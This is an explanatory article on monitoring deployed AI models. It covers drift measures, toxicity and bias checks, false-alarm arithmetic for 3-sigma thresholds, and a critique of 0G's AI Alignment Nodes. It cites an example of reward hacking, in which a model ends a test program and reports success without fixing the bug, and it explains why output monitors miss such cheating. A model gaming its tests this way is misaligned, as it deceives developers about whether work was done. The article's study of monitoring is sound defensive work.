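# Alignment monitoring nodes: how they watch deployed AI models for drift, toxicity, bias and reward hacking, and what their thresholds are worth

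## What an alignment monitoring node is

An alignment monitoring node is a machine or network service that reads the output of a deployed AI model and raises an alarm when the output looks harmful or differs too much from the model's earlier output. The node is separate from the model and usually has no access to its internal workings. "Alignment" means agreement between what an AI system does and what people want it to do. Most of the monitored models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer a prompt by producing one word, or piece of a word, at a time.

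Developers test such models before release, but the tests take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use, and a model may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give these two reasons for monitoring models after release in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. After holding three workshops and reviewing 87 papers, they still call best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology "nascent".

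The phrase "alignment monitoring node" has no standard meaning. Here, a monitor is a program that reads a model's outputs and gives a score or an alarm, and a monitoring node is the machine or network participant that runs one or more monitors. The best-known product under such a name comes from 0G, a blockchain company whose foundation sold licences for "AI Alignment Nodes" in November 2024. Most monitors don't involve blockchains, and AI developers run many of their own.

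### One check, from sample to alarm

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot on its website, and one node watches only for rude replies. Before the launch, the shop's engineers collect 2,000 replies that they find acceptable on the whole. They run each reply through a scorer, a much smaller AI model that rates text from 0 to 1, with higher scores for nastier text. Twenty of the 2,000, or 1%, score above 0.8, mostly because they repeat a customer's swear words. These scores are the baseline against which the node will compare later replies.

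After the launch, the node draws a random batch of 500 replies, called the window, every hour. It scores each reply and counts those above 0.8. At the baseline rate it should find about 5, though chance may make it 3 in one hour and 8 in another. The engineers therefore set a threshold, the count at which the node raises an alarm. They choose 12, which in this case matches a common rule of three standard deviations above the average. One afternoon the count reaches 14. The node sends a message with those 14 replies to the engineer on duty, who reads them and decides whether to switch the chatbot off, go back to an earlier version or do nothing.

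The engineer does not yet know the cause. An update may have changed the model, a failed delivery may have filled the chat with angry customers whose language the chatbot repeats, the firm that supplies the scorer may have replaced it without notice, or the result may be due to chance. Output drift is any change in the distribution of a model's outputs relative to the baseline, whatever the cause, so a node that measures drift measures the combined effect of all these causes. It also misses anything the scorer does not measure. For example, if the chatbot starts quoting the wrong refund policy in polite language, the count stays at 5.

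Many monitors judge each output alone instead of using a window. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study a simple one in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, in which an external model scores the output and an alarm follows if the score crosses a threshold. They set the threshold with a statistical procedure that keeps a chosen kind of error below a chosen limit. Checking each output can stop a bad reply before the customer reads it, which a window cannot do, though a window can reveal a shift that no single reply would show.

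Designers can easily leave out the last step, in which somebody receives the alarm. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a harmless output that the monitor flags, and a false negative is a harmful output that it misses. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the shop's engineers flag replies that score above 0.6 instead of 0.8, they will catch more insults but also flag more harmless replies.

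Harmful outputs are rare in most deployments, so even with a low false positive rate, the people who review alarms may see mostly false ones. If 10 of 10,000 replies are abusive, a monitor that catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990 will raise about 100 false alarms alongside the 8 correct ones. Its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is then about 7%. If half the replies were abusive, the same monitor's precision would be almost 99%. A precision figure is therefore of little use unless the developer also reports the share of bad cases in the test.

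For checks on windows, the corresponding quantity is the false alarm rate, the share of checks that raise an alarm although nothing has changed. An hourly check runs 8,760 times a year, so at a false alarm rate of 1% the engineer would respond to about 88 false alarms a year. Researchers who want to compare monitors without choosing a threshold often report the AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

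### What monitors look for

Toxicity is the easiest of the usual targets to picture, for example when a chatbot calls a customer an idiot. The insult is in a single reply, so a scorer can find it there.

Bias often can't be detected from a single output. Suppose a model drafts job references and receives the same career history twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. It describes the man as brilliant and the woman as pleasant to work with. Neither letter would trouble a reader who saw it alone. To find the bias, a monitor must compare outputs about different groups of people, so it must know or guess which group each output is about.

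A statistical anomaly is an output, or a batch of outputs, that is unusual, whether or not it is harmful. For example, a chatbot that has always answered in English in under 150 words might produce 900 words in three languages. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) traces many failures of safety and alignment to kinds of prompts or responses that the developers did not foresee. This is the best argument for flagging outputs just because they are unusual. The drawback is false alarms, since customers ask odd questions every day and odd answers to them may be correct.

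Reward hacking begins in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developers want. For example, developers who want working software may reward a model whenever its code passes a set of automatic tests. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers from November 2025, gives the example of a command that immediately ends the test program and reports success, so the model earns the reward without the tests running or the bug being fixed.

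In the experiment that example comes from, researchers found that a model which learned such tricks also behaved worse on other alignment tests, some of which had nothing to do with code. What may look like petty cheating therefore interests people who worry about goal divergence, a difference between what a model's behaviour pursues and what its developers intended. Such cheating is hard to detect with a monitor that reads outputs, because an honest model would also report "all tests pass", and any evidence of cheating would be in the code.

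### 0G's AI Alignment Nodes

0G, short for Zero Gravity, builds a blockchain network for AI. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, so that no single owner can rewrite it. These computers, called nodes, earn the network's digital currency, or tokens, for their work. Validator nodes confirm transactions, and storage nodes hold data. Alignment nodes are meant to monitor the other nodes and the AI models that run on the network.

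0G's documentation page *AI Alignment Nodes*, as it stood in September 2026, objects to centralised AI because outsiders cannot inspect it, one organisation makes all the decisions, and a system may drift from its purpose undetected. DL Research's *Building the Foundation for an Open AI Economy*, an undated report that cites spending plans for 2025 and openly argues the case for 0G, adds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's in-house monitoring depends on the incentives of a single organisation. These objections have some merit, because a developer who owns the only monitor can ignore an alarm that would be expensive to act on, and nobody outside will know.

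It is harder to establish what the nodes do, and the dates of the sources matter. When 0G Foundation (2024) announced the sale on 22 October 2024, it wrote that the nodes would monitor drift and keep AI "accurate, unbiased, and secure" as the network matured, with these functions arriving in phases. The landing page from the same month, *0G AI Alignment Node Sale*, gave the larger mission as making AI a public good. 0G's *What is an AI Alignment Node?*, also from October 2024, was more specific about the order. The nodes would first check whether validator, storage and security nodes followed the network's rules, and "in the near future" they would also monitor the drift of AI models. 0G's *Introduction* to the node sale has the same sentence.

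The sale opened to buyers on an approved list on 11 November 2024 and to the public on 13 November. The network went live in September 2025. 0G's *Node Sale FAQ*, revised after that launch, answers the question of when operators can begin with "AI Alignment utility went live in 2025", but does not specify which functions went live. In September 2026, the documentation page still said that the nodes "will" track model drift, verify outputs, monitor performance and flag anomalies as the network's AI capabilities expand.

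Two other accounts describe the nodes' work in the present tense. 0G's company post *AI Alignment Nodes*, which has the same main title as the documentation page, is undated but was written before the token's launch. It describes nodes that "continuously monitor" the other nodes so that operations and AI outputs stay accurate. DL Research describes nodes that already track outputs, detect drift and flag hallucinations (confident false statements) or bias. Neither account gives a method or a result. The documentation probably deserves more weight because 0G writes it for people who will run the software. Its most natural reading is that the checks on other nodes came first and that model monitoring was still to come in September 2026.

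The technical papers do not supply what the sales pages leave out. 0G Labs' *0G's Whitepaper* (2024), the company's own summary of an early version, dated 5 September 2024, covers storage, incentives and database functions but has no section on alignment nodes. A fuller draft, Zero Gravity Labs' *0G* (2024), followed on 28 November, about two weeks after the public sale opened. It presents alignment as a motive, arguing that if a few organisations monopolise AI, its values may diverge from those of the wider population. It does not mention alignment nodes, drift or any threshold for an alarm, and its roadmap contains only "TBA".

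The paper does cover verification, which a reader could confuse with monitoring. Providers who sell computing on the network must register a way for customers to verify each result, for example with sealed hardware that produces proof of which program it ran. Such a proof can show that the right model processed the right prompt. It can't show whether the answer was biased or abusive, because a harmful model can run correctly and still give a harmful answer. If "verify outputs" in the documentation means this kind of check, it describes a useful service other than monitoring.

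None of these documents names a divergence measure (the formula for the distance between outputs and baseline), a threshold or an error rate. They also don't specify which outputs a node would sample or what baseline it would use. The nodes are to alert "the network" and provide data for governance decisions, but the documents don't specify who has to act or how fast. By contrast, *KL divergence explosion*, a page of instructions for a small open-source tool that monitors models during training, gives the quantity to measure, the baseline (the last 100 training steps) and two alarm levels, at 3 and 4.5 standard deviations above the average. A reader can therefore test whether those settings are good.

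### What a 64-megabyte node could run

In the user guide, which is more technical, 0G tells operators to download version 1.0.0 of a ready-made program and explains how to install it, but not what it computes. The settings in the guide are the log's level of detail, the node's address and the private key of the wallet that holds the licence. None of them identifies a model to watch, a baseline or a threshold. A further command registers the operator on the blockchain. The checklist for a healthy node requires only status reports without errors, and logs with steady activity and no repeated crashes. The program could contain a drift test that the guide omits, but an operator who followed the guide would have no way to know.

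The alignment node needs at least one processor core at 2.1 GHz, 10 GB of disk space, a 10-megabit connection and 64 MB of memory. 0G's October 2025 comparison of its node types lists 16 GB of memory for a storage node and 64 GB for a validator, about 250 and 1,000 times as much.

A little arithmetic gives an idea of what 64 MB allows. A modest text classifier, such as one might use to score toxicity, has about 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That is the size of the base version of BERT, a language model from 2018. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes 2 bytes, so the parameters alone take

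110,000,000 × 2 bytes = 220,000,000 bytes, or about 220 MB,

which is more than three times the whole memory of the minimum node. Cruder precision does not rescue it. At 8 bits per parameter the classifier needs 110 MB, and at 4 bits it needs 55 MB, which leaves 9 MB for the operating system, the node program and the text under examination. The disk has room for the parameters, and a patient programmer could load them a piece at a time, but a node that worked this way would struggle to keep up with a busy model. The large language models that many developers now use as monitors are hundreds or thousands of times bigger again.

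A node with the minimum hardware would in practice have to send text to a model elsewhere to have its content judged. Its connection could handle this, since ordinary replies are a few thousand bytes long. But the quality of the monitoring, and a good part of its independence, would then depend on whoever ran that other model. 0G also gives "inference jobs" (running AI models) as an example of the nodes' tasks, which is hard to reconcile with 64 MB unless the work happens on other machines or operators buy hardware far above the minimum.

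The hardware can still handle light work, such as checking whether a storage node answers a request or doing arithmetic on scores that another machine has already produced. The hourly count in the shop example needs a few bytes, and a table of 10,000 word frequencies would fit in 80 kilobytes. A network of small nodes could therefore compare statistics with a baseline fairly well, but its results would depend on the other machine's scores being correct.

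A thousand nodes are better than one when their mistakes are independent, because most of them will catch what a few miss. If they all run the same program and consult the same model, they will all miss the same things. 0G also allows an owner to operate several licences on one server, so the number of licences does not show how many separate observers there are.

### What the rewards pay for

A licence is a non-fungible token, a unique entry on a blockchain, that gives its holder the right to operate a node. The foundation offered licences in 32 price tiers starting at 0.05 ether, or $156.50 at the rate of $3,130 per ether that 0G fixed for the sale. Buyers took 131,750 of the 175,500 licences and left 43,750 unsold, according to 0G's *AI Alignment Node Rewards*, a post on how the company would share out the leftover tokens.

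0G set aside 15% of all its tokens, 150 million, for licence holders. The terms are in 0G's *AI Alignment Node Rewards*, a companion post with the same main title, which 0G's *The ØG Newsroom* dates to 21 September 2025. Each licence brings at least 854.7 tokens. The owner gets a third of them, 282.05, even if the node never runs, but most of that third is subject to a deduction if claimed within the first year. The other 572.65 accrue over 36 months, at about half a token a day, only if the node is active. Owners who do not want to run a machine can delegate the licence to a service company for a fee or a share of the tokens.

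About 37 million tokens from unsold licences go to the remaining owners, on further conditions. 0G reserves a third for owners who delay their claims and the rest for owners who have at least one active node and also stake tokens, which means locking them up as a deposit.

Neither post makes payment depend on finding anything. 0G reduces the reward of a node that is "offline or non-compliant", but does not define "non-compliant" there. The term could cover a node that missed an obvious failure, but the company mentions no penalty for missed failures or false alarms. Under the published terms, a node that stays connected for three years and never reports a drifting model earns as much as one that reports every case correctly.

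0G's design for storage nodes is much stricter. Zero Gravity Labs pays them through a scheme called Proof of Random Access. A node must fetch a randomly chosen piece of the stored data, combine it with other values and run the result through a hash function, which turns any data into a short and practically unpredictable number. It repeats this until the number falls below a target, then submits the proof to a program on the blockchain, which checks it and releases the reward. A node that has deleted the data cannot easily pass. The check works because the challenge has one right answer that a simple program can recognise. The ledger holds no such answer for whether a job reference is biased or a chatbot has drifted in a way that matters. To pay nodes for correct detection, 0G would have to create known answers, for instance by planting outputs it already knew were bad and recording which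 nodes caught them.

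## How theory measures a shift from the baseline

An engineer measures drift by comparing the latest outputs with a baseline and using a formula to turn the difference into a number. The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the formula, because it determines what an alarm can mean.

### Three things people call a baseline

"Baseline", or "training baseline", can mean the data used to train the model, a reference model's answers to a fixed list of prompts, or live outputs from a period when everyone was satisfied with the system.

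Training data is a common baseline for older kinds of statistical model. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) defines drift as any difference between the shares of categories in the training data and in real use. This suits a bank whose model learned from 50,000 loan applications and now reads new ones, but it suits a chatbot poorly, because a chatbot's answers differ from the web pages, books and code in its training data from the first day. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measures how far training has moved a model's written reasoning from a related baseline, human language in general. That is sensible for studying training, but it would not tell a shop whether its chatbot had changed since launch.

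Answers to fixed prompts make a more useful baseline. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) submit the same prompt many times, with fixed model settings and no memory of earlier attempts, then group the answers that mean the same thing and count them. They can repeat this later and compare the counts. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) also collect baseline answers and compare later ones with them, to find out whether the model behind a commercial service has changed.

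Live outputs from an accepted period reflect real use better than any list of prompts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) takes its baseline from "nominal conditions", in which the model is known to perform satisfactorily. But the record also reflects whatever users happened to ask at the time. If a shop records its baseline in a quiet March, it will see drift in the week before Christmas because customers are asking different questions.

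From here on, "baseline" means recorded answers or live outputs, not training data. Both show how the system behaved when people accepted it, though they may have been wrong to accept it. If a model that drafts job references favoured men throughout the accepted period and still does to the same degree, its distance from the baseline is zero. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also allow a baseline set from outside, such as the share an expert expects each answer to have, or a single correct answer with a share of 100%. The distance then measures error instead of change.

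### How outputs drift while the model stays the same

A model's parameters can stay fixed for months while its outputs drift. The simplest cause is a change in what users ask. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) also attributes drift to changes in the documents the system looks up, the tools it uses, the feedback it receives and the policy on refusals. For example, if a shop replaces a clear returns page with a vague one, a chatbot that looks up the page may start to hedge about refunds.

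The operator can also intervene between the model and the user. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) lists several ways to do so without touching the parameters, including hidden instructions and adjustments to the scores from which the system picks each next word. The paper proves that such adjustments can exactly produce any set of probabilities over the words the model could already choose. For each word, the operator adds to its score the logarithm of the wanted probability divided by the present one. A different model with no adjustment could produce the same output, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether the parameters have changed. The argument is sound, though Camargo accepts that timing measurements or access to the operator's systems may still reveal the cause.

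Serving software, which runs the model and distributes requests among machines, has subtler effects. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Servers process several users' requests in one batch, and a different batch can mean a different order of addition. The numerical effect is usually tiny, but if two words are almost tied, the model may pick the other one, which then affects the rest of the reply. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an argument from researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that changes in the size and shape of these batches often explain why identical requests get different answers. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the software which schedules requests and stores partial results can also alter the output,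 so fixing the arithmetic alone is not enough.

Such noise counts as drift only if its pattern changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks and found that the probabilities for the next word fluctuated around their averages. A new type of chip or a software update could shift those averages. An alarm would then correctly signal a change in the outputs, even though nobody had changed the model.

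### From replies to shares

The usual formulas compare how often each outcome occurs, but whole replies almost never repeat. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. Two batches of 500 long replies will share few or no replies, so a formula that treated each distinct reply as its own category would give nearly the maximum difference every time, even if nothing had changed.

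A monitor therefore reduces the text to something simpler. It can sort replies into categories, such as refusals and answers, or give each reply a score, as in the shop example, and divide the scale into bins. It can also use another model to turn each reply into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

Whoever chooses the reduction decides what counts as a change. Garcia-Lorite and Merino sorted answers by hand and recommend validating the sorting as part of the measurement. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that measures drift along several dimensions and lets experts weight them, on the grounds that a change in what users want matters far more than a change in how formally they write.

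### KL divergence, step by step

Suppose that a monitor sorts a chatbot's replies into three categories and finds these shares:

| Category | Baseline | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 5% | 8% |
| Hedge | 15% | 17% |
| Comply | 80% | 75% |

Write p for a category's share in the baseline and q for its share in the window. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence of the window from the baseline is

KL(window, baseline) = Σ q ln(q/p),

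where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up the results for all categories. The logarithm is positive for a category that has become more common and negative for one that has become rarer. Here the sum is

0.08 ln(0.08/0.05) + 0.17 ln(0.17/0.15) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.80)
= 0.03760 + 0.02128 − 0.04840
= 0.0105.

Identical shares give zero, any difference gives a positive number, and there is no upper limit. The KL divergence is not symmetric. With the baseline first, the sum is

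0.05 ln(0.05/0.08) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.17) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.75)
= −0.02350 − 0.01877 + 0.05163
= 0.0094.

The two values are close because the shift is small, but the order can matter a great deal for a larger shift. If threats rise from 0.1% of replies to 5%, the divergence is 0.148 with the window first and only 0.046 with the baseline first. If threats fall from 5% to 0.1%, the two values are swapped. Ba therefore recommends putting the window first to detect new kinds of output, and the baseline first to detect the disappearance of old ones. New kinds are usually more important when monitoring for harmful behaviour.

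The formula fails for a new category. If the baseline contains no threats, p is zero and the formula divides by zero. Ba describes two common repairs, leaving out the term and merging categories until none is empty, and considers both unsatisfactory. Leaving out the term is especially bad for a safety monitor, because the term represents a kind of output that nobody had seen before.

Engineers who can read the probability of every possible next token can compare two versions of a model without sorting replies into categories. They compute the KL divergence between the versions at each token and add up the results along the reply. Few outsiders can do this. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned token probabilities on request, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

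### Other measures of distance

The population stability index, or PSI, comes from credit scoring, where, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025), its main use is to compare the data behind a model with the data it meets in use. Its formula is

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p),

which equals the sum of the two KL divergences. In the example it is 0.0105 + 0.0094, or about 0.020. The categories contribute very unequally. Refusals supply 0.0141, about 71% of the total, although their share rose by only 3 percentage points while the share of compliant replies fell by 5. PSI responds to relative changes, and refusals grew by more than half. Ba recommends a similar breakdown, for a related statistic, to show engineers which categories to look at after an alarm.

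PSI has the same difficulty with empty categories as KL divergence. When the raw data are scores, PSI also depends on the bins. A single bin covering the whole scale gives a PSI of zero however much the scores shift. Engineers often place the edges so that each bin holds an equal share of the baseline. Swapping the baseline and the window then moves the edges and can change the result. Fixing the categories in advance avoids this problem. Whether 0.020 justifies an alarm depends on the threshold and on the size of the window, since small windows produce larger values by chance.

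Total variation is easier to interpret. Its formula is

TV = ½ Σ |q − p|,

where the vertical bars mean that every difference counts as positive. The result here is ½ × (0.03 + 0.02 + 0.05) = 0.05, so five replies in every hundred would have to move to another category to turn one set of shares into the other. It ranges from 0 to 1 and can handle empty categories. Its weakness is that it treats a rise in threats from 0% to 5% exactly like a rise in polite greetings from 40% to 45%.

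Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both sets of shares with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(window, average) + ½ KL(baseline, average).

Any category that occurs in the baseline or the window also occurs in the average, so the formula never divides by zero in a term that contributes to the result. Ba therefore recommends the formula when some categories are small. In the example, the average shares are 6.5%, 16% and 77.5%, and the divergence is 0.0025, out of a maximum of ln 2 (about 0.693).

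Readers of monitoring reports need to know which version of the measure was used. Garcia-Lorite and Merino use logarithms to base 2, which sets the maximum at 1 and would give 0.0036 for the same data. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* takes the square root of the base-2 value, which would give 0.060. A threshold of 0.05 would raise an alarm with the square root but not with the other two versions.

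Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only samples and a rule for rating how similar two outputs are, without bins or probabilities. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the squared MMD as the average similarity between pairs from one sample, plus the average between pairs from the other, minus twice the average between mixed pairs. If nothing has changed, a baseline reply resembles a window reply about as much as it resembles another baseline reply, so the result is close to zero.

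A crude rule gives two replies a similarity of 1 if they fall into the same category and 0 otherwise. In the example, the probability of a match is 0.6650 for two random baseline replies, 0.5978 for two window replies, and 0.6295 for one of each. The squared MMD is therefore 0.6650 + 0.5978 − 2 × 0.6295 = 0.0038, which equals the sum of the squared differences between the category shares. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a rule of this type to test whether a provider has changed a model that chooses between software tools.

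With embeddings or strings of text, the similarity rule can score two items as partly alike. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares replies only when they answer the same prompt, and scores them by how many substitutions would turn one into the other. That rule would treat "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, that's beyond me" as very different, though a good embedding would place them close together. MMD doesn't require choosing bins, but the choice of similarity rule affects the result in much the same way.

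| Measure | Value in the example | Range | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (window, baseline) | 0.0105 | 0 upwards | Shares in categories or bins, or token probabilities. Anything in the window must also occur in the baseline |
| PSI | 0.020 | 0 upwards | Shares in categories or bins, none of them empty on one side only |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0 to 1 | Shares or token probabilities |
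| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0025 | 0 to 0.693 | Shares or token probabilities |
| Squared MMD | 0.0038 with the matching rule | Depends on the rule | Samples and a similarity rule |

### Separating the prompts from the model

None of these values shows whether the users or the system changed. To find out, the engineer has to record each prompt together with its reply. The KL divergence between the pairs in the window and the pairs in the baseline then splits exactly into two parts, by a result called the chain rule:

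KL(pairs) = KL(prompts) + average KL(replies to the same prompt).

The average is over the prompts in the window. The input part, KL(prompts), measures how far the mix of prompts has moved, and the other term, the model part, measures how differently the system now answers the same prompt. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) splits a related quantity in the same way and calls the parts covariate shift and concept shift.

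Two hypothetical histories of the chatbot show why this matters. In the baseline, 10% of prompts are sensitive and 90% are ordinary. The chatbot refuses 32% of sensitive prompts, hedges on 33% and complies with 35%. It refuses 2% of ordinary prompts, hedges on 13% and complies with 85%. Weighted by each group's share of prompts, these rates give the earlier overall figures of 5% refused, 15% hedged and 80% complied with.

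In one case, the chatbot stays the same, but sensitive prompts rise to 20% of the total, perhaps after a news story. In the other, the mix of prompts stays the same, but an update makes the chatbot refuse about 5% of ordinary prompts and hedge on about 15%. The overall shares become 8%, 17% and 75% in both cases.

| | Users changed | Chatbot changed |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of the overall shares | 0.0105 | 0.0105 |
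| Input part | 0.0444 | 0 |
| Model part | 0 | 0.0204 |

A monitor that counts only refusals, hedges and compliant replies cannot distinguish these histories. The divergence of the pairs is larger than 0.0105 in both cases because the overall shares do not capture all of the difference.

Fixed probe prompts isolate the model part. If a node submits the same 100 prompts every day, each equally often, the mix of prompts is the same in the baseline and the window, so the input part is zero. Any divergence beyond chance must come from the way the system answers. The probes would detect no change in the history where only the users changed, but they would detect the update in the other history as long as the list included enough ordinary prompts. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* discusses a similar measure of forgetting, which averages the KL divergence between an original model and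 a further-trained version over prompts from a task, with the original as the first argument.

However, the model part includes everything other than the prompt that affects the answer. If the probes pass through the shop's ordinary system, a new hidden instruction or a rewritten returns page will affect their answers just as an update to the model's parameters would. Probes therefore rule out the users as the cause but don't solve Camargo's problem.

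Probes also cannot reveal changes in answers to prompts that nobody thought to include. Live data has a similar gap. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) stresses that two systems' responses can be compared only for inputs that both have received. If customers start writing in Portuguese for the first time, the baseline contains no replies to Portuguese messages, and no formula can recover how the chatbot would have answered those messages in March.

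### Good and bad changes

Even a perfect measurement of the model part shows only how much the answers have changed. Garcia-Lorite and Merino make this point about Jensen–Shannon divergence, and it applies to the other measures too. PSI, for example, is symmetric. If refusals rise from 5% to 8%, hedges rise from 15% to 17% and compliance falls from 80% to 75%, PSI is 0.020, and it is 0.020 again if an engineer completely reverses the change. Unless the original change was neutral, one of these shifts is an improvement and the other a deterioration.

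KL divergence depends on the order in which the two distributions are compared, but that order doesn't show whether a shift is good or bad. The chatbot could be refusing more requests for help with stalking a former partner, which it should have refused all along, or more questions from nurses about a safe dose. Both count as refusals, so the distances are the same.

To judge whether a shift is an improvement, we need to know which outputs are better. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest adding up the shares of undesirable outcomes, or giving each outcome a cost. If a refusal costs the shop $4 because the customer telephones instead, a hedge costs $1 and a compliant reply costs nothing, the average cost per reply rises from $0.35 to $0.49. By this measure the replies got worse, but that result depends on the cost someone chose for a refusal.

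Zhang and colleagues measure the model's average loss instead of distance, where loss is a score from 0 to 1 for how wrong an answer is. Their monitor raises an alarm when there is high confidence that the running average exceeds the baseline's loss by more than a chosen tolerance, so a harmless shift should rarely trigger it. Somebody must supply correct answers for some of the outputs at every check. To reduce that work, Zhang and colleagues let another model label most of the data and use a small set of true labels to correct its errors.

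## What theory says about 3-sigma and other thresholds

A monitor raises an alarm when the distance from the baseline crosses a threshold. Many monitors set the threshold at 3 sigma from the average, where sigma is the standard deviation of the statistic when nothing has changed.

The 3-sigma rule comes from manufacturing. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs introduced the control chart, a graph of a measurement over time with a line at the average and a limit on each side. A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a cause. Shewhart wrote that his limits had to be justified by evidence that they worked, not by theorems. *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual false alarm risk of about two in a thousand as "purely arbitrary" and leaves the choice to whoever bears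 the risk.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

If a statistic follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), it lands more than 3 sigma from its average 0.27% of the time, 0.135% on each side. The false alarm rate is therefore 0.27% per check. If the checks are also independent, the average wait for a false alarm is 1/0.0027, or about 370 checks. For one metric checked every hour, that is about 15 days, which most engineers would accept.

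A node that checks 100 independent metrics every hour makes 2,400 checks a day, so it raises

2,400 × 0.0027 = 6.48

false alarms a day. At least one metric gives a false alarm in about 24% of hours. An engineer who receives six or seven of these every day will probably stop reading them.

### Rare events break the rule

These figures assume a normal distribution. For any distribution with a finite sigma, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of landing at least k sigma from the average to 1/k², which for 3 sigma is 1/9, or 11%. A statistic reaches this limit if, in every 18 checks, it equals its average 16 times, lands 3 sigma above it once and lands 3 sigma below it once. Few real metrics behave this way, and for distributions with a single peak the limit falls to 4.9%.

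Counts of rare events cause more trouble in practice, and toxic outputs are usually rare. Suppose that a chatbot produces an average of 0.5 toxic outputs a day, independently of one another. The daily count then follows a Poisson distribution, in which sigma is the square root of the average. The upper limit is 0.5 + 3 × 0.707 = 2.62, so a count of 3 raises an alarm. The probability of 3 or more is

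1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.125) = 1.4%,

about ten times the 0.135% that the normal distribution predicts for the upper side. The chatbot would cause about five false alarms a year instead of one every two years.

The lower limit has the opposite problem. It never raises an alarm, because it is below zero and a count cannot be negative. If the toxicity scorer breaks and returns zero for everything, the failure will look like a drop in toxicity.

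The shop's chatbot has the same problem in a milder form. Its node samples 500 replies an hour, of which an average of 5 normally score above the toxicity cut-off, and raises an alarm at 12 or more. The exact probability of 12 or more is 0.52%, which means about 46 false alarms a year, whereas a normal distribution would give 12 a year. Raising the threshold to 14 lowers the probability to 0.06%. But if the share of replies above the cut-off doubled to 2%, the node would then take an average of 7.5 hours to raise an alarm, compared with 3.3 hours at a threshold of 12.

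### Dependent outputs and short baselines

Many metrics on a dashboard come from the same replies, so they move together. This bunches the false alarms without changing their average number. If all 100 metrics were copies of one another, the engineer would have about 15 quiet days followed by 100 alarms at once.

Dependence between replies is a bigger problem, because it makes sigma larger than the usual formula predicts. Xie argues that a deployed model's outputs form a dependent process, since users react to earlier replies and tools feed their results back into the conversation. Suppose the shop's 500 replies come from 50 conversations of ten replies each, and the flags on two replies from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the hourly count is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what the formula for independent replies gives, so sigma is 1.38 times as large. A limit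 meant to be at 3 sigma is then actually at 2.2 sigma. Even with a normal distribution, the false alarm rate rises from 0.27% to about 3%.

Engineers can avoid this mistake by measuring how much the hourly counts varied during the accepted period, but that period needs to be fairly long. NIST quotes Shewhart's advice to collect at least 25 samples of four measurements before concluding that a process is stable, and warns that published false alarm rates assume the average and sigma are known. If engineers estimate both from only 10 windows of a normally distributed statistic, the next window has a 1.9% chance of falling outside the 3-sigma limits, seven times the nominal rate. The chance is 0.9% with 20 windows and 0.36% with 100.

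Those percentages are averages over all the baselines the engineers might have drawn, but the engineers use only one. The shop found 20 nasty replies in 2,000, but a chatbot with a true rate of 1.4% could easily have produced the same count. If the true rate were 1.4%, the threshold of 12 would cause more than one false alarm a day for as long as the shop kept its baseline.

### A rolling baseline can follow the drift

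The instructions in *KL divergence explosion* are for rlwatch, a free program that monitors reinforcement learning runs. At each training step, its KL detector measures the KL divergence between the model and a reference model, usually a copy from before the training, and compares it with the average over the last 100 steps. If the values were independent and normally distributed, chance alone would trigger a warning (3 sigma) about once in 740 steps and a critical alert (4.5 sigma) about once in 290,000. But KL divergence often rises in bursts, and the instructions suggest raising the sigma multiplier to 5 if harmless bursts trigger too many warnings.

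According to rlwatch's *Detectors*, a detector does not repeat an alert of the same severity within 100 steps, and the program sends at most 50 alerts per run by default. These limits reduce the number of alerts without making the detector more accurate, and after 50 false alerts in a run, the program would not send a real one.

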